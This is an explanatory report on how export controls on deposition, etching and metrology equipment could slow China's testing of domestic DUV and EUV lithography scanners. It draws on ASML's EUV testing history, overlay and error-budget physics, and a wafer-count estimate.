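# How export controls on deposition, etching and metrology tools limit the testing of advanced lithography machines

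## The tools of a chip line and the claim about testing

A lithography machine, or scanner, prints the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer, the thin disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut finished chips. The most advanced scanners come from one Dutch company, ASML. Since 2019 export controls have kept them out of China, where several firms and a state project are trying to build their own. Developers of a new scanner have to run wafers through it in a working chip factory (a "fab") and fix the problems they find. A fab also contains machines that add material to the wafer, remove material from it, measure it or search it for defects. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to advanced versions of those tools too. If engineers cannot perfect a scanner without them, these restrictions also slow China's efforts to build its own scanners.

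### One layer of a chip

A fab builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above. Each patterned layer goes through much the same cycle of steps, and an advanced chip often takes hundreds of cycles, according to Fuller's (2023) assessment of the American controls on chipmaking equipment.

The cycle begins with deposition, in which a tool covers the wafer with a thin film of the material the layer needs, such as an insulator or a metal. Most of these tools form the film from a chemical vapour. The most precise kind, atomic layer deposition, can lay down a film a single atom thick. In a survey of the chip supply chain, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2021) called atomic layer deposition essential for leading-edge chips.

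Next, a machine called a track drips resist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the wafer, spins the wafer to spread the resist evenly, and bakes it. The wafer then enters the scanner, which finds the marks left by earlier layers, lines up the new pattern with them, and projects the pattern from a mask onto the resist, one small field at a time. The remaining error in position between the new layer and the one beneath it is called the overlay. The wafer then returns to the track, where a developer solution washes away the exposed resist (or, with some resists, the unexposed part) and leaves a stencil.

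At this point the pattern exists only in a soft, temporary coating. Etching makes it permanent by removing the film beneath wherever the coating leaves it bare. Etching tools usually do this with an ionised gas, because a gas can cut straight down, while a liquid tends to etch sideways as well. For the smallest features, fabs use atomic layer etching, which removes material in extremely thin steps. Other machines then strip off the coating, clean the wafer and, where necessary, polish it flat for the next layer.

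Metrology and inspection take place between these steps. Metrology tools measure the thickness of a film, the width of a printed line or the overlay between two layers, while inspection tools look for defects such as a broken line or a stray particle. The industry calls the two together process control. In ordinary production, these tools protect the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and Fuller regards a lack of good process control tools as a severe handicap for a fab. When a new scanner is being tested, they also supply most of the evidence about what it did to the wafer.

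### Wavelengths, nodes and multipatterning

The fineness of the pattern depends mainly on the light. Engineers usually express the limit as a half-pitch, which is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

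Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm) and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, which lowers the limit to about 10 nm at the 0.33 aperture of ASML's standard models. EUV machines are far more difficult to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. McGuire (2025) told a committee of the US Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that a laser produces the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second.

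Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing process a "node" and name it by a length, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. In the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, the most tightly packed wires are about 40 nm apart from centre to centre. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gives the rule of thumb that each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the node before.

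Wires 40 nm apart have a half-pitch of 20 nm, which is much smaller than immersion DUV can print in one exposure. Fabs make them by multipatterning. They may split a dense layer over two or more exposures, each of which prints some of the lines. Or they may print one set of lines, deposit a film on both sides of each line and etch away the original line, leaving two thin lines in its place. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way with immersion machines. Multipatterning adds steps and moves part of the patterning from the scanner to the deposition and etching tools. EUV moves some of that work back to the scanner, since one EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures and the steps between them.

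### The toolmakers

Five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to McGuire's figures. ASML, which makes scanners, is the only seller of EUV machines and has nearly all of the market for immersion DUV, with Nikon of Japan holding the small remainder. Of the three American companies, Applied Materials is strongest in deposition, Lam Research in etching, and KLA in metrology and inspection. Tokyo Electron, from Japan, sells deposition and etching tools.

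In China four names recur among the developers of scanners:

- Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is the oldest. Its established products are "dry" machines, which have no water film and print coarser patterns. In November 2026 the company said that Chinese chipmakers were running them in mass production, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, a state-media report.
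- Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up that dates from about 2022, has built an immersion DUV prototype. Its parent is SiCarrier, an equipment maker with roots in Huawei.
- Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company set up in August 2023, has taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng and leads the production of Chinese immersion machines. Its role came to light through an unnamed source in Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026).
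- A state project in Shenzhen, with Huawei as coordinator, is working on EUV. Its prototype produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer by the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

Most of what outsiders know about the Shenzhen project comes from anonymous sources, but Huawei's Richard Yu told foreign journalists in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV equipment. The Russian-language report of his statement, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), gives no date for the machine. Smaller firms are working on parts of the problem. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a prototype light source from the start-up Langdao Silex that performs far below what a production machine needs.

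SiCarrier is unusual because it also sells the tools used alongside a scanner. Tom's Hardware counted around 30 of its products at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, including machines for deposition, etching and metrology. Such a group could in principle develop both a scanner and the equipment for testing it.

### The claim and its premises

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote with the publication The Substrate in 2026, argues that controls on these other tools could hold back Chinese scanners. The forecast takes the years that ASML needed as its baseline and then gives reasons why China might be faster or slower. One reason it might be slower, covered in a single paragraph of three sentences, is limited access to complementary tools, the equipment a chip line needs beside the scanner. The forecast argues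 that controls on these tools could limit China's advanced-node capacity (the number of wafers a month that its fabs can process at the 7 nm class or better), and that this would limit testing. Without good enough tools for deposition, etching and metrology, Chinese engineers might not be able to test EUV machines properly, or learn how to work with them, at the 5 nm node and beyond.

AI Futures Project does not estimate how long the delay would be or how likely it is. The claim applies only to EUV at 5 nm and below, a stage that no Chinese scanner has reached. Immersion DUV differs because SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, already runs a 7 nm line with imported equipment, and a Chinese immersion machine can be tested in that line.

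For the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. Testing a scanner requires a capable line around it.
2. A weak line yields less information from each wafer, so that engineers need more wafers, or more time, to learn the same thing.
3. The export controls cover the tools that matter for this.
4. China cannot get adequate tools in another way, whether from its existing stock, from its own manufacturers, or from foreign suppliers through gaps in the rules.
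5. The resulting delay affects the supply of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models.

AI Futures Project gives some support to premise 1 elsewhere in the forecast. It argues that a toolmaker can tune a scanner only with data from real wafers in capable fabs, and that ASML depended on close work with TSMC for this. Makers of other kinds of equipment also depend on fabs. KLA uses the data from its machines in advanced fabs to make the next ones more precise, and Fuller thinks this has put it far ahead of possible competitors. But fabs can be more or less capable, and engineers can answer some questions about a scanner with a short loop, which takes a wafer through only a few process steps and needs very little other equipment. Premise 1 is therefore doubtful as an all-or-nothing statement, and the argument depends a good deal on premise 2.

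The forecast also contains material that supports premise 2, in the paragraph before the one on complementary tools. Less experienced engineers may be unable to tell whether a fault on a wafer comes from the scanner or from another step, and if yields are low to begin with, fewer wafers are fit for testing. AI Futures Project attributes both problems to Chinese chipmakers' inexperience and does not connect them with export controls. But poor etching or metrology tools would also make faults harder to trace, even for a very good team.

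Premise 3 can hold without premise 4, because fabs sometimes obtain tools despite export controls. Fuller recounts that SMIC obtained American equipment that only its most advanced plant could plausibly use by ordering it for older plants. The difficulty with premise 5 is that poor facilities for testing wafers may not hinder the Shenzhen engineers much if they spend the next several years working on a light source that is too weak.

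### From production to testing

CSET's researchers had treated these tools as a means of pressure on China well before 2026, but for a different reason. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called lithography equipment the "primary choke-point" in China's supply of AI chips, and deposition, etching and process control equipment "secondary choke-points". A choke point here is an input that China needs and only a few foreign countries can provide. Lithography came first because it was the most concentrated part of the industry, with one supplier of EUV machines and two of immersion machines. The other tools were mostly a fallback in case the Dutch government would not restrict ASML, since the United States and Japan could still restrict the equipment their own firms dominated.

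In January 2021 Khan compared three policies in more detail. Controls on lithography alone would be simple and precise, since each type of scanner is used for a particular range of nodes. Controls on the other tools alone would be harder to draft, because some of those tools serve many nodes, and they would probably lose their effect sooner, because Chinese toolmakers had their best prospects outside lithography. CSET's survey from the same year supports this for etching, where it found that only the atomic layer tools were a choke point. Controls on all the tools would be the most complicated, but Khan saw them as insurance in case Chinese engineers produced a good scanner sooner than expected. Without controls on the other tools, China could then import the rest of the line for new fabs.

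All of this concerns production, as does Khan and Flynn's broader argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) that China could hardly build or maintain advanced fabs without foreign equipment. On the production view, controls on complementary tools start to limit China once it has a scanner worth installing. Khan even expected in 2019 that controls on lithography alone would somewhat reduce sales of the other tools, because China would have no use for an etching machine without a scanner. The claim about testing adds the reverse dependence, that the scanner cannot mature without the etching machine.

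If lithography scanners and the other chipmaking tools only have to work together in the finished fab, China can develop them in parallel and wait for whichever takes longer. But if developing a scanner requires the other tools, some of that work cannot start until they are good enough, and the two delays partly add up. How much they add up depends on how much of a scanner's testing requires a complete, advanced line.

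## What testing a lithography machine requires

Engineers test a scanner in stages, and they need more equipment around it at each stage. Companies divide the work differently, but most of it fits into five stages:

1. In source and optics tests, engineers check the light, the lenses or mirrors, and the moving parts. They expose no wafers.
2. In resist exposures, they print patterns in resist on otherwise bare wafers.
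3. In short loops, they add a few deposition and etching steps that make the pattern permanent, for example as a set of metal wires.
4. In full flows, they take wafers through the whole chipmaking sequence and test the circuits electrically.
5. In production runs, which last for months, they find out how many wafers the machine can expose, how much of the time it is available and how many defects it causes.

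The stages overlap, since a new light source or lens sends the engineers back to the beginning.

A news report that a machine "works" can refer to almost any of these stages. A machine that makes light may still be in source and optics tests, as the Shenzhen prototype was in the summer of 2026. A machine that prints a pattern has reached resist exposures, and one that makes a working chip has completed a full flow at least once. Only long production runs can show that a fab can use the machine at a profit. AI Futures Project forecasts commercial production rather than an earlier stage because a machine may produce light, or a few chips under controlled conditions, many years before then. ASML's EUV machines printed patterns in early 2006 and contributed to working test chips in 2008, but the first products containing chips made with EUV went on sale only in 2019, according to *Tracing the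 Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

### Source and optics tests

In an EUV machine the most important thing to test is the power of the light. Fomenkov (2016), in *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM*, a set of ASML slides, breaks it down as follows:

EUV power = laser power × conversion efficiency × transmission × (1 − dose overhead)

The conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's energy that the tin droplets turn into usable EUV light, and the transmission is the share of that light that reaches the scanner. The dose overhead is power engineers hold in reserve so that every part of the wafer gets the same amount of light. Between its early sources and the best one on its test stands in 2016, ASML raised the efficiency from 0.8 to 5.5 per cent and cut the overhead from 45 to 10 per cent, while power rose from 10 to 210 watts. Part of the gain came from adding a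 weak laser pulse that flattens each droplet into a disc before the main pulse hits it.

Testing the light source requires lasers, vacuum chambers and light sensors, but no chip production line. ASML could estimate, without exposing any wafers, how evenly a source would expose them. Banine (2013), in *EUV lithography*, reported 32 hours of running at 40 to 50 watts, enough light for about 1,330 wafers, in which 99.7 per cent of the chips would have received a dose within half a per cent of the target. ASML also passed wafers through its NXE:3300B model more than 900,000 times to test reliability. Plain wafers are enough for testing the handling mechanism, and engineers can reuse them.

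So this stage requires no complementary tools, old or new. EUV mirrors do require special coating and measuring machines, but those belong to the optics supplier, not the chip line. However, results on a test stand can be much better than those of machines in use. When ASML had reached 210 watts in its own laboratory, its customers' machines were running at 80 watts.

### Resist exposures

Next, engineers coat plain wafers with resist, expose them and inspect the result to learn how fine a pattern the machine can print, how even the lines are across the wafer, and how far out of focus the wafer can be before the image blurs. ASML did this in its own factory before it shipped any EUV machines. In February 2006, ASML (2006) reported 35 nm images across the full 26 mm width of the exposure slit, while the optics were still undergoing final checks. The first images from its High-NA machines,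 which raise the numerical aperture of EUV from 0.33 to 0.55, came similarly early. Intel says they followed a coarse calibration of the optics, sensors and stages.

This stage requires a track, which must be close to the scanner because many resists begin to change soon after exposure. It also requires an electron microscope to measure the lines. With an old microscope, engineers can tell that the machine has printed something, but they may not be able to tell whether it meets its specification. Fomenkov reports line widths for ASML's NXE:3350B that vary by less than 1 nm across a wafer. To confirm a figure like that, engineers need a microscope with much smaller measurement errors.

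Overlay tests need wafers that already carry a pattern. The scanner aligns a new pattern either to one it printed itself or, in a harder test, to one that a different scanner printed on a reference wafer. A fab that prints a few layers with EUV and the rest with immersion DUV depends on the harder test. Banine reported overlay errors of 1.3 nm for an NXE:3300B against its own pattern and 3.4 nm against an immersion machine's pattern. Reference wafers normally have etched marks, so making them requires an etcher, but the marks are large enough for an old one. A developer can also order the wafers from elsewhere.

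### Short loops

A pattern can look good in resist and still be unusable in a chip. *High NA EUV lithography*, from imec, the Belgian research institute where ASML has tested its machines since 2006, explains that a High-NA scanner's resolution describes only the image that reaches the wafer. The pattern left after etching also depends on the resist, the films under it and the etching process. In 2024 imec printed lines in resist with a pitch of 16 nm (a half-pitch of 8 nm), but it expects the limit for usable structures to be larger.

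Engineers find out what is usable by making simple structures and passing a current through them. In an experiment that imec (2025) reported in February, a High-NA scanner printed lines at 20 nm pitch in a single exposure, and imec turned them into metal wires of two shapes. One was a long wire folded back and forth, so that a break anywhere stops the current. The other was a pair of interlocking forks that should not touch, so that current flows only if a stray bridge connects them. More than 90 per cent of the structures worked. Engineers used the test and electron-beam inspection to determine whether random defects were mostly breaks or mostly bridges. Later in 2025 imec etched wires directly out of a ruthenium film, and all of those at 20 nm pitch passed the electrical test, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography*.

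For a loop like this, a developer needs deposition tools for the metal and for the film under the resist, an etcher, cleaning equipment, and instruments for finding defects and measuring current. Older tools would be enough for the fairly coarse wire pitch of a 28 nm chip, but fine EUV patterns are harder to etch because the resist is thinner. In imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*, Steven Scheer explains that a High-NA image stays sharp over a depth two to three times smaller than in earlier EUV machines, which is one reason for using thinner resist. Thin resist wears away quickly, so the etcher has to cut the film beneath while removing very little of the resist. An advanced etcher could be indispensable for steps like this.

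### Full flows

In a short loop, engineers test one pattern in isolation. A full flow also shows whether the pattern lands correctly on the layers beneath it and whether the transistors still work afterwards. Engineers can use the new scanner for only some of the layers. In 2008 imec made small memory cells of a 32 nm design, printing the transistors' fins and gates with an immersion machine and only the 50 nm-wide contact holes with ASML's first EUV model (Solid State Technology, *IMEC, ASML*, 2008). The following year it printed two layers of a 22 nm cell with EUV. Hermans, Baudemprez and colleagues (2009), in *Stability and imaging of the ASML EUV alpha demo tool*, report that imec kept the overlay of those layers to 15 nm.

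A developer who tests a new scanner by making a circuit needs all the tools of a chip line, including an established scanner for the other layers. The tools have to suit the circuit, which can be much coarser than the finest pattern the new scanner can print. New tools apparently mattered for imec's small SRAM cells. *IMEC reports major progress in EUV* (2008) describes Applied Materials, with its most advanced deposition systems, as key to making the structures, and Nanowerk's *IMEC presents functional 22nm SRAM cells fabricated using EUV technology* (2009) also mentions the company's most advanced systems. Such announcements tend to be generous to suppliers, and neither shows that older systems would have failed. Still, they are some of the most direct evidence that complementary tools matter when engineers test an EUV scanner.

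### Production runs

A fab also has to know whether a scanner can do the same thing thousands of times. The simplest measure is throughput. *Productivity gains*, a chart of ASML's figures, begins with 9 wafers an hour in early 2014, or 216 a day if the machine ran without a break. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Update on performance of EUV system* reports that later that year a customer exposed 637 wafers in a day on an NXE:3300B, in an endurance test that simulated production. In February 2015, ASML (2015) reported that TSMC had exposed 1,022 in 24 hours.

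A machine's output on a good day is a poor guide to its output over an ordinary month. A year later, when several machines had passed 1,000 wafers on their best days, one customer averaged 800 a day over a two-week trial, according to Fomenkov. ASML also measured availability, the share of time a machine was working or ready to work. The best four-week averages for five customers' machines ranged from 75 to 85 per cent.

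Some tests of a lithography machine need only an old chip line, or none at all. Engineers can measure throughput and availability on wafers that are never etched, as long as the scanner exposes them realistically. To find out how many chips the scanner spoils, they have to finish the chips, which takes a line advanced enough to make the product and large enough to keep up with the scanner. The testing also needs someone who has a use for the wafers, such as a chipmaker developing a new process, which runs thousands of them for its own reasons while the toolmaker learns from every one.

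### How ASML tested its EUV machines

ASML (2006) announced in August 2006 that it had shipped its first two EUV machines, the alpha demo tools. One went to imec and the other to a research centre of the State University of New York in Albany, where IBM and other chipmakers worked. The machine at imec did not complete its acceptance test until 2008. Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009) put the alpha tools' speed at 5 wafers an hour, which was enough for research institutes but too slow for a factory.

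The next model, the NXE:3100, went first to a Samsung research site in 2010. ASML built six, according to WikiChip. ASML (2011) told investors that by the third quarter of 2011 it had delivered five, and that customers had exposed just over 2,500 wafers on them in total to develop process recipes. ASML was short of money by then, and in 2012 it asked its main customers to fund further development in exchange for shares. VerWey reports that Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each.

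ASML began delivering the NXE:3300B in 2013 and the NXE:3400B, its first model for high-volume production, in 2017. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) reports that customers exposed about 0.9 million wafers on all EUV models in 2018 and 2.5 million in 2019. Average availability was still only about 75 per cent, partly because ASML kept stopping the machines to upgrade them.

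| Machine | First shipped | EUV power | Throughput | Wafers exposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha demo tool | 2006 | about 2 W | 5 an hour | – | WikiChip; Stoeldraijer and colleagues |
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 10 W | up to 10 an hour | over 46,000 by mid-2013 | WikiChip; Banine |
| NXE:3300B | 2013 | 80 W in 2016 | over 1,000 on the best days | over 405,000 by spring 2016 | Fomenkov |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | – | 140 an hour in 2018 | 3.4 million in 2018–2019, with other models | *Productivity gains*; Cutress |

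Samsung and TSMC began selling chips made with EUV in 2019, and TSMC started production at 5 nm in 2020. By the end of 2020, EUV scanners had exposed 26 million wafers, 9 million of them in the last quarter, according to ASML (2021). This total probably counts a wafer again each time it returns to the scanner for another layer. AI Futures Project quotes the TSMC director in charge of EUV describing TSMC and ASML as "one team".

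This history only partly supports the first premise, that a scanner needs a capable line around it. ASML's partners had the best chip lines in the world, yet it took more than a decade to get from the first test chips to products. VerWey names the light source as the last major hurdle, so for much of this time a better etcher would have made little difference. Intel also had a good line and had paid more than anyone else, but it needed seven years to bring these machines into full production, according to The Star's *Intel says new ASML machines are in production, with positive results* (2025).

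The wafer counts also help show when export controls could leave China with too little advanced-node capacity for testing, as AI Futures Project suggests they might. In the three years to mid-2013, all the NXE:3100 machines together exposed about 42 wafers a day, which a modest research line could process. The NXE:3300B averaged about 15,000 a month from early 2014 to spring 2016. Fomenkov does not say how many of those wafers went on to other tools, but if most did, the machines needed access to a small factory. So while an EUV scanner is as slow as ASML's early ones, its developers need good complementary tools much more than they need many of them. Capacity becomes a constraint later, when the scanner can run at close to production speed.

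### The High-NA laboratory

In June 2024, ASML and imec opened a joint laboratory around the first prototype High-NA scanner at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. ASML (2024) lists a track, metrology tools, and systems for handling wafers and masks around the scanner, but does not mention an etcher or a deposition tool. Chipmakers could use the laboratory to develop processes before their own scanners were running, and makers of materials and other equipment also had access.

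The laboratory did not need a full line because imec has one in Leuven, across the Belgian border. Scheer describes the laboratory as an extension of imec's cleanroom, with exposures in Veldhoven and part of the work before and after them in Leuven. Before the first exposures, imec had prepared wafers with suitable films and developed matching etching processes. The partners also installed dedicated inspection tools in the laboratory. One of their goals was to reduce faults to one contact hole in a million, and they chose electron-beam inspection to find them.

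In March 2026 imec received a newer High-NA scanner in Leuven. According to its announcement, *Imec receives the world’s most advanced High NA EUV system*, connecting the scanner directly to metrology and patterning equipment speeds up the cycles of learning. Imec has an obvious reason to defend an expensive purchase, but it already had access to a scanner in Veldhoven and evidently thought it worth having one beside its other tools.

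Chipmakers have put High-NA into use much faster than the first EUV machines. Intel received the first commercial one in 2024 and exposed 30,000 wafers in one quarter, as The Star reported in February 2025. A year later the total for all customers had reached 500,000. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) reports that ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, then expected companies to need another two to three years of testing before full production. But by September 2026 Intel was already using High-NA for selected layers of some of its processors, and the total for all customers had passed one million wafers, according to ASML (2026). Availability across all High-NA machines was 84 per cent in July, and *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a target of 90 per cent for the fourth quarter.

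The well-equipped laboratories probably contributed to this speed. ASML also had two advantages that a Chinese developer would lack: High-NA machines use the same wavelength as the earlier ones, and ASML had already spent years making a light source that was strong enough.

### Incomplete and divided lines

A developer with a track and an electron microscope but no etcher can complete the source and optics tests and, with reference wafers from elsewhere, most of the resist exposures. It can also run the scanner for weeks to measure throughput and availability. It cannot complete a short loop, because it has no way to turn the resist pattern into wires, and so it cannot do a full flow or find out how many chips the scanner spoils. The laboratory in Veldhoven used such equipment to print the first 10 nm lines from a High-NA scanner, but imec tests electrically because some of the defects that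 matter appear only after etching. A developer without an etcher could spend a long time improving images in ways that would not make better chips.

The tools that a lithography site lacks may also be at another site. In the test that produced the 2008 chips, the American company AMD built transistors with immersion lithography at its fab in Dresden, Germany. It then shipped the wafers to Albany, where AMD and IBM used the alpha demo tool to print the first layer of metal wiring, according to *AMD, Partners Produce Test Chip Using EUV Lithography* (2008). After etching and metal deposition, the transistors behaved like those made entirely with immersion machines, NordicHardware reports. The trade journalist Levenson adds that they worked on three wafers, with an overlay error of less than 18 nm. AMD still had to add more wiring before it could test large blocks of memory.

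Developers can run short loops and most of a full flow by shipping wafers between sites, even on different continents. Only the track has to be beside the scanner. This doesn't work for production runs, because developers can't ship thousands of half-finished wafers back and forth every week and still learn quickly. Dividing the work helps a Chinese developer only if a site within reach has the right etching and deposition tools. A single well-equipped research line might be enough for the early stages.

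A mature line can run several useful tests of a more advanced scanner. For example, a fab that makes 28 nm chips can test an immersion scanner meant for 7 nm chips. Both nodes use the same wavelength of light, and each exposure in a 7 nm process prints lines not much closer together than those of a 28 nm chip, so the fab's track and etchers can handle the wafers. The scanner's developer can complete short loops with single exposures, a full flow for a 28 nm chip, and long production runs that show how reliable the scanner is.

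The fab cannot show whether the scanner is accurate enough for multipatterning. In the densest layers of a 7 nm chip, the second exposure may have to place its lines midway between those of the first. If the lines are 20 nm wide with gaps of 20 nm, an overlay error of 5 nm leaves gaps of 15 and 25 nm, which can ruin the circuit. Most 28 nm chips would still work with the same error. With modern metrology tools, the fab could still measure the overlay directly, but it would not learn how the error affects the yield of a 7 nm chip.

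A developer can also start testing an EUV scanner on an older production line. AMD's chips of 2008 used a 45 nm process, although the industry wanted EUV for much finer nodes (Haavind and Montgomery, 2008). A 28 nm line could likewise print one layer with EUV today. This would show that the scanner can help make a working chip, but not that it can make the finest layers of a 5 nm chip. To test that, the developer would have to etch those finer patterns, which the etchers on a 28 nm line were not built to do.

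## How weak surrounding tools hide a lithography machine's faults

When test wafers have faults, the engineers developing a new scanner have to work out which ones the scanner caused. Poor deposition and etching tools make this harder by adding faults of their own, and poor metrology tools make it harder by measuring the wafers less precisely. Engineers then need more wafers or more time to learn the same thing about the scanner. This is the second premise of the argument about export controls.

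### Finding the tool at fault

Tracing a defect to the step that caused it is difficult even in the best fabs. The latest chipmaking processes have more than a thousand steps, according to *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025). There are too many settings for engineers to vary each one in turn, so diagnosis still depends largely on experts working case by case.

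Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, tried to automate tracing defects to the steps that caused them, using the records of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany. Their model predicts a wafer's defects from the steps it has gone through, and if the prediction rises suddenly after one step, that step may be the cause. For one bad wafer, the prediction rose where the wafer had waited unusually long at certain tools, so the likely cause was delay. Even a fab like this can have too little data, because engineers try many recipes at once and sometimes only one wafer has gone through a given combination of steps.

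Measuring the wafer between steps is simpler, if the right instruments are available. *Chemical Mechanical Planarization for Ta-based Superconducting Quantum Devices* (2023) reports measurements of features about 110 nm wide after lithography, etching and polishing. After lithography, the width of the features in the resist varied by less than 2 per cent across the wafer. After etching it varied more, but only beyond 75 mm from the centre, which points to the etcher. Someone who measured only the finished wafer could easily have blamed the scanner for this variation.

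### How other steps imitate lithography errors

Many of the films in a chip are under stress and stretch or squeeze the wafer beneath them, which moves the features already on it. Brunner, Menon and colleagues (2013) explain in *Characterization of wafer geometry and overlay error on silicon wafers* that processing can change a wafer's size by about two parts per million, or 600 nm across a 300 mm wafer. The scanner corrects nearly all of this change by measuring marks across the wafer before exposure and adjusting for shift, rotation and scale.

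This correction works well only if the stress is even. To test uneven stress, the researchers, from IBM and KLA, coated wafers with a highly stressed film and etched parts of it away. They exposed both layers of each wafer on the same scanner. Where the stress was even, the overlay error left after correction was under 5 nm. On a wafer whose centre kept most of its stress while the outer part lost it, the error was about 20 nm. (Both figures are three standard deviations, the industry's usual measure of spread.) The researchers made the stress uneven on purpose, but a deposition tool that lays down an uneven film or a furnace that heats the wafer unevenly has the same kind of effect.

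Etching can shift a pattern too. The ions in an etcher should hit the wafer at a right angle, but near the edge they often arrive at a slant, so the bottom of a hole ends up to one side of its top. Engineers have found shifts of 4 to 15 nm at the wafer's edge, while the best scanners have an overlay error of about 1 nm. Engineers can compensate by making the scanner print slightly to one side. This keeps the chips usable but doesn't fix the etcher, so a later change in the etcher will look like a new scanner error.

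Sometimes the cause is an earlier process step. Wu, He and colleagues (2016), in *Study on overlay AEI-ADI shift on contact layer of advanced technology node*, investigated an overlay error that changed between measurement in resist and measurement after etching. They concluded that stress in a thick film had made the resist lean, although the etcher would be the more obvious cause.

Polishing can damage the marks that the scanner uses for alignment. Schneir, Jobe and Tsai (1997), in *High-resolution profilometry for CMP process control*, describe marks that polishing had worn down more on one side than the other. The scanner's sensor measures the position of a lopsided mark incorrectly, so the scanner prints the whole layer out of position even though the scanner itself isn't broken. Schneir and colleagues call the resulting loss of yield difficult to trace. Scanners now have better alignment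 sensors, but they still rely on marks that other tools have etched, coated and polished.

The measurement itself may also be wrong. If an electron microscope's beam is slightly tilted, a line appears wider or narrower than it is, and two microscopes with different tilts give different widths for the same line. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST compared three methods of measuring lines about 13 nm wide (*Titanic overconfidence*, 2026). Allowing for the differences between the methods' results, they put the uncertainty at ±0.8 nm. The target in an industry roadmap is ±0.17 nm by 2028.

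Engineers can often tell these errors apart by where they occur. A fault in the scanner's lens recurs at the same place in every exposure field, while slanted etching is worst at the edge of the wafer. But location can also be misleading. On another of their wafers, Brunner and colleagues gave the left side of every field low stress and the right side high stress, as a chip with unevenly spread circuits might. The overlay error from left to right more than doubled, to about 10 nm, and it recurred in every field as a lens fault would.

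### Error budgets

Engineers track these contributions in an error budget, which divides the total error a chip can tolerate among its sources. For advanced chips, the total is usually the edge-placement error, the distance between where the edge of a feature should be and where it is. *Understanding advanced DRAM edge placement error budget and opportunities for control* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) includes line-width variation, local position errors and overlay in the budget. Harm Dillen of ASML estimates that overlay makes up about a third of the total and that local variation between features is the largest part, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Managing yield with EUV lithography and stochastics*. Most of the edge-placement error would therefore remain even if the scanner had no overlay error.

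When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Mack (2021), whose company Fractilia sells software for measuring this kind of variation, applied this rule to 24 nm contact holes printed with EUV. Hole size varied by about 3.3 nm in total (three standard deviations). Random effects in the exposure and the resist accounted for about 2.6 nm, the mask for 1.7 nm and slow variation across the wafer for 1.0 nm. Metrology added 1.0 nm of systematic error and 0.67 nm of random error, together roughly an eighth of the total variance, which anyone ignoring metrology error would have attributed to the lithography.

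Small random errors can use up most of the allowance for a scanner's overlay error. Mack and Adel (2023), in *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics*, modelled a process of roughly the 5 nm class in which one EUV exposure cuts lines spaced 28 nm centre to centre. For no more than one cut in a million to fail, the permissible range of misplacement was about 3.5 nm wide when the random spread in overlay was 0.8 nm, but only 0.5 nm wide when the spread was 1.2 nm. A scanner that is good enough for a production line with a small random spread will therefore appear to fail on one with a larger spread.

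When multipatterning replaces one EUV exposure with four immersion exposures, the overlay errors and process variations of the four exposures accumulate, as Mack explained in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*.

### How many wafers a comparison needs

The rule for adding variances also gives a rough idea of how much poor tools slow down a test. Suppose that engineers measure the overlay of each wafer. The readings vary from wafer to wafer for three reasons:

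measured variance = scanner variance + process variance + metrology variance

The process variance covers everything that the other tools do to the wafer. Now the engineers adjust the scanner and want to know whether the average overlay has changed, so they compare a group of wafers from before the adjustment with a group from after it. If they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift, they need

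wafers per group ≈ 15.7 × measured variance ÷ shift²

The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. The formula assumes that the wafers are independent.

The following table uses invented inputs. The shift is 0.5 nm in every row, and the scanner's own spread is 1.5 nm. All spreads are one standard deviation.

| Line | Process spread | Metrology spread | Measured variance | Wafers per group |
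|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tools throughout | 1 nm | 0.3 nm | 3.34 nm² | about 210 |
| Poor metrology only | 1 nm | 1 nm | 4.25 nm² | about 270 |
| Poor process tools only | 3 nm | 0.3 nm | 11.34 nm² | about 710 |
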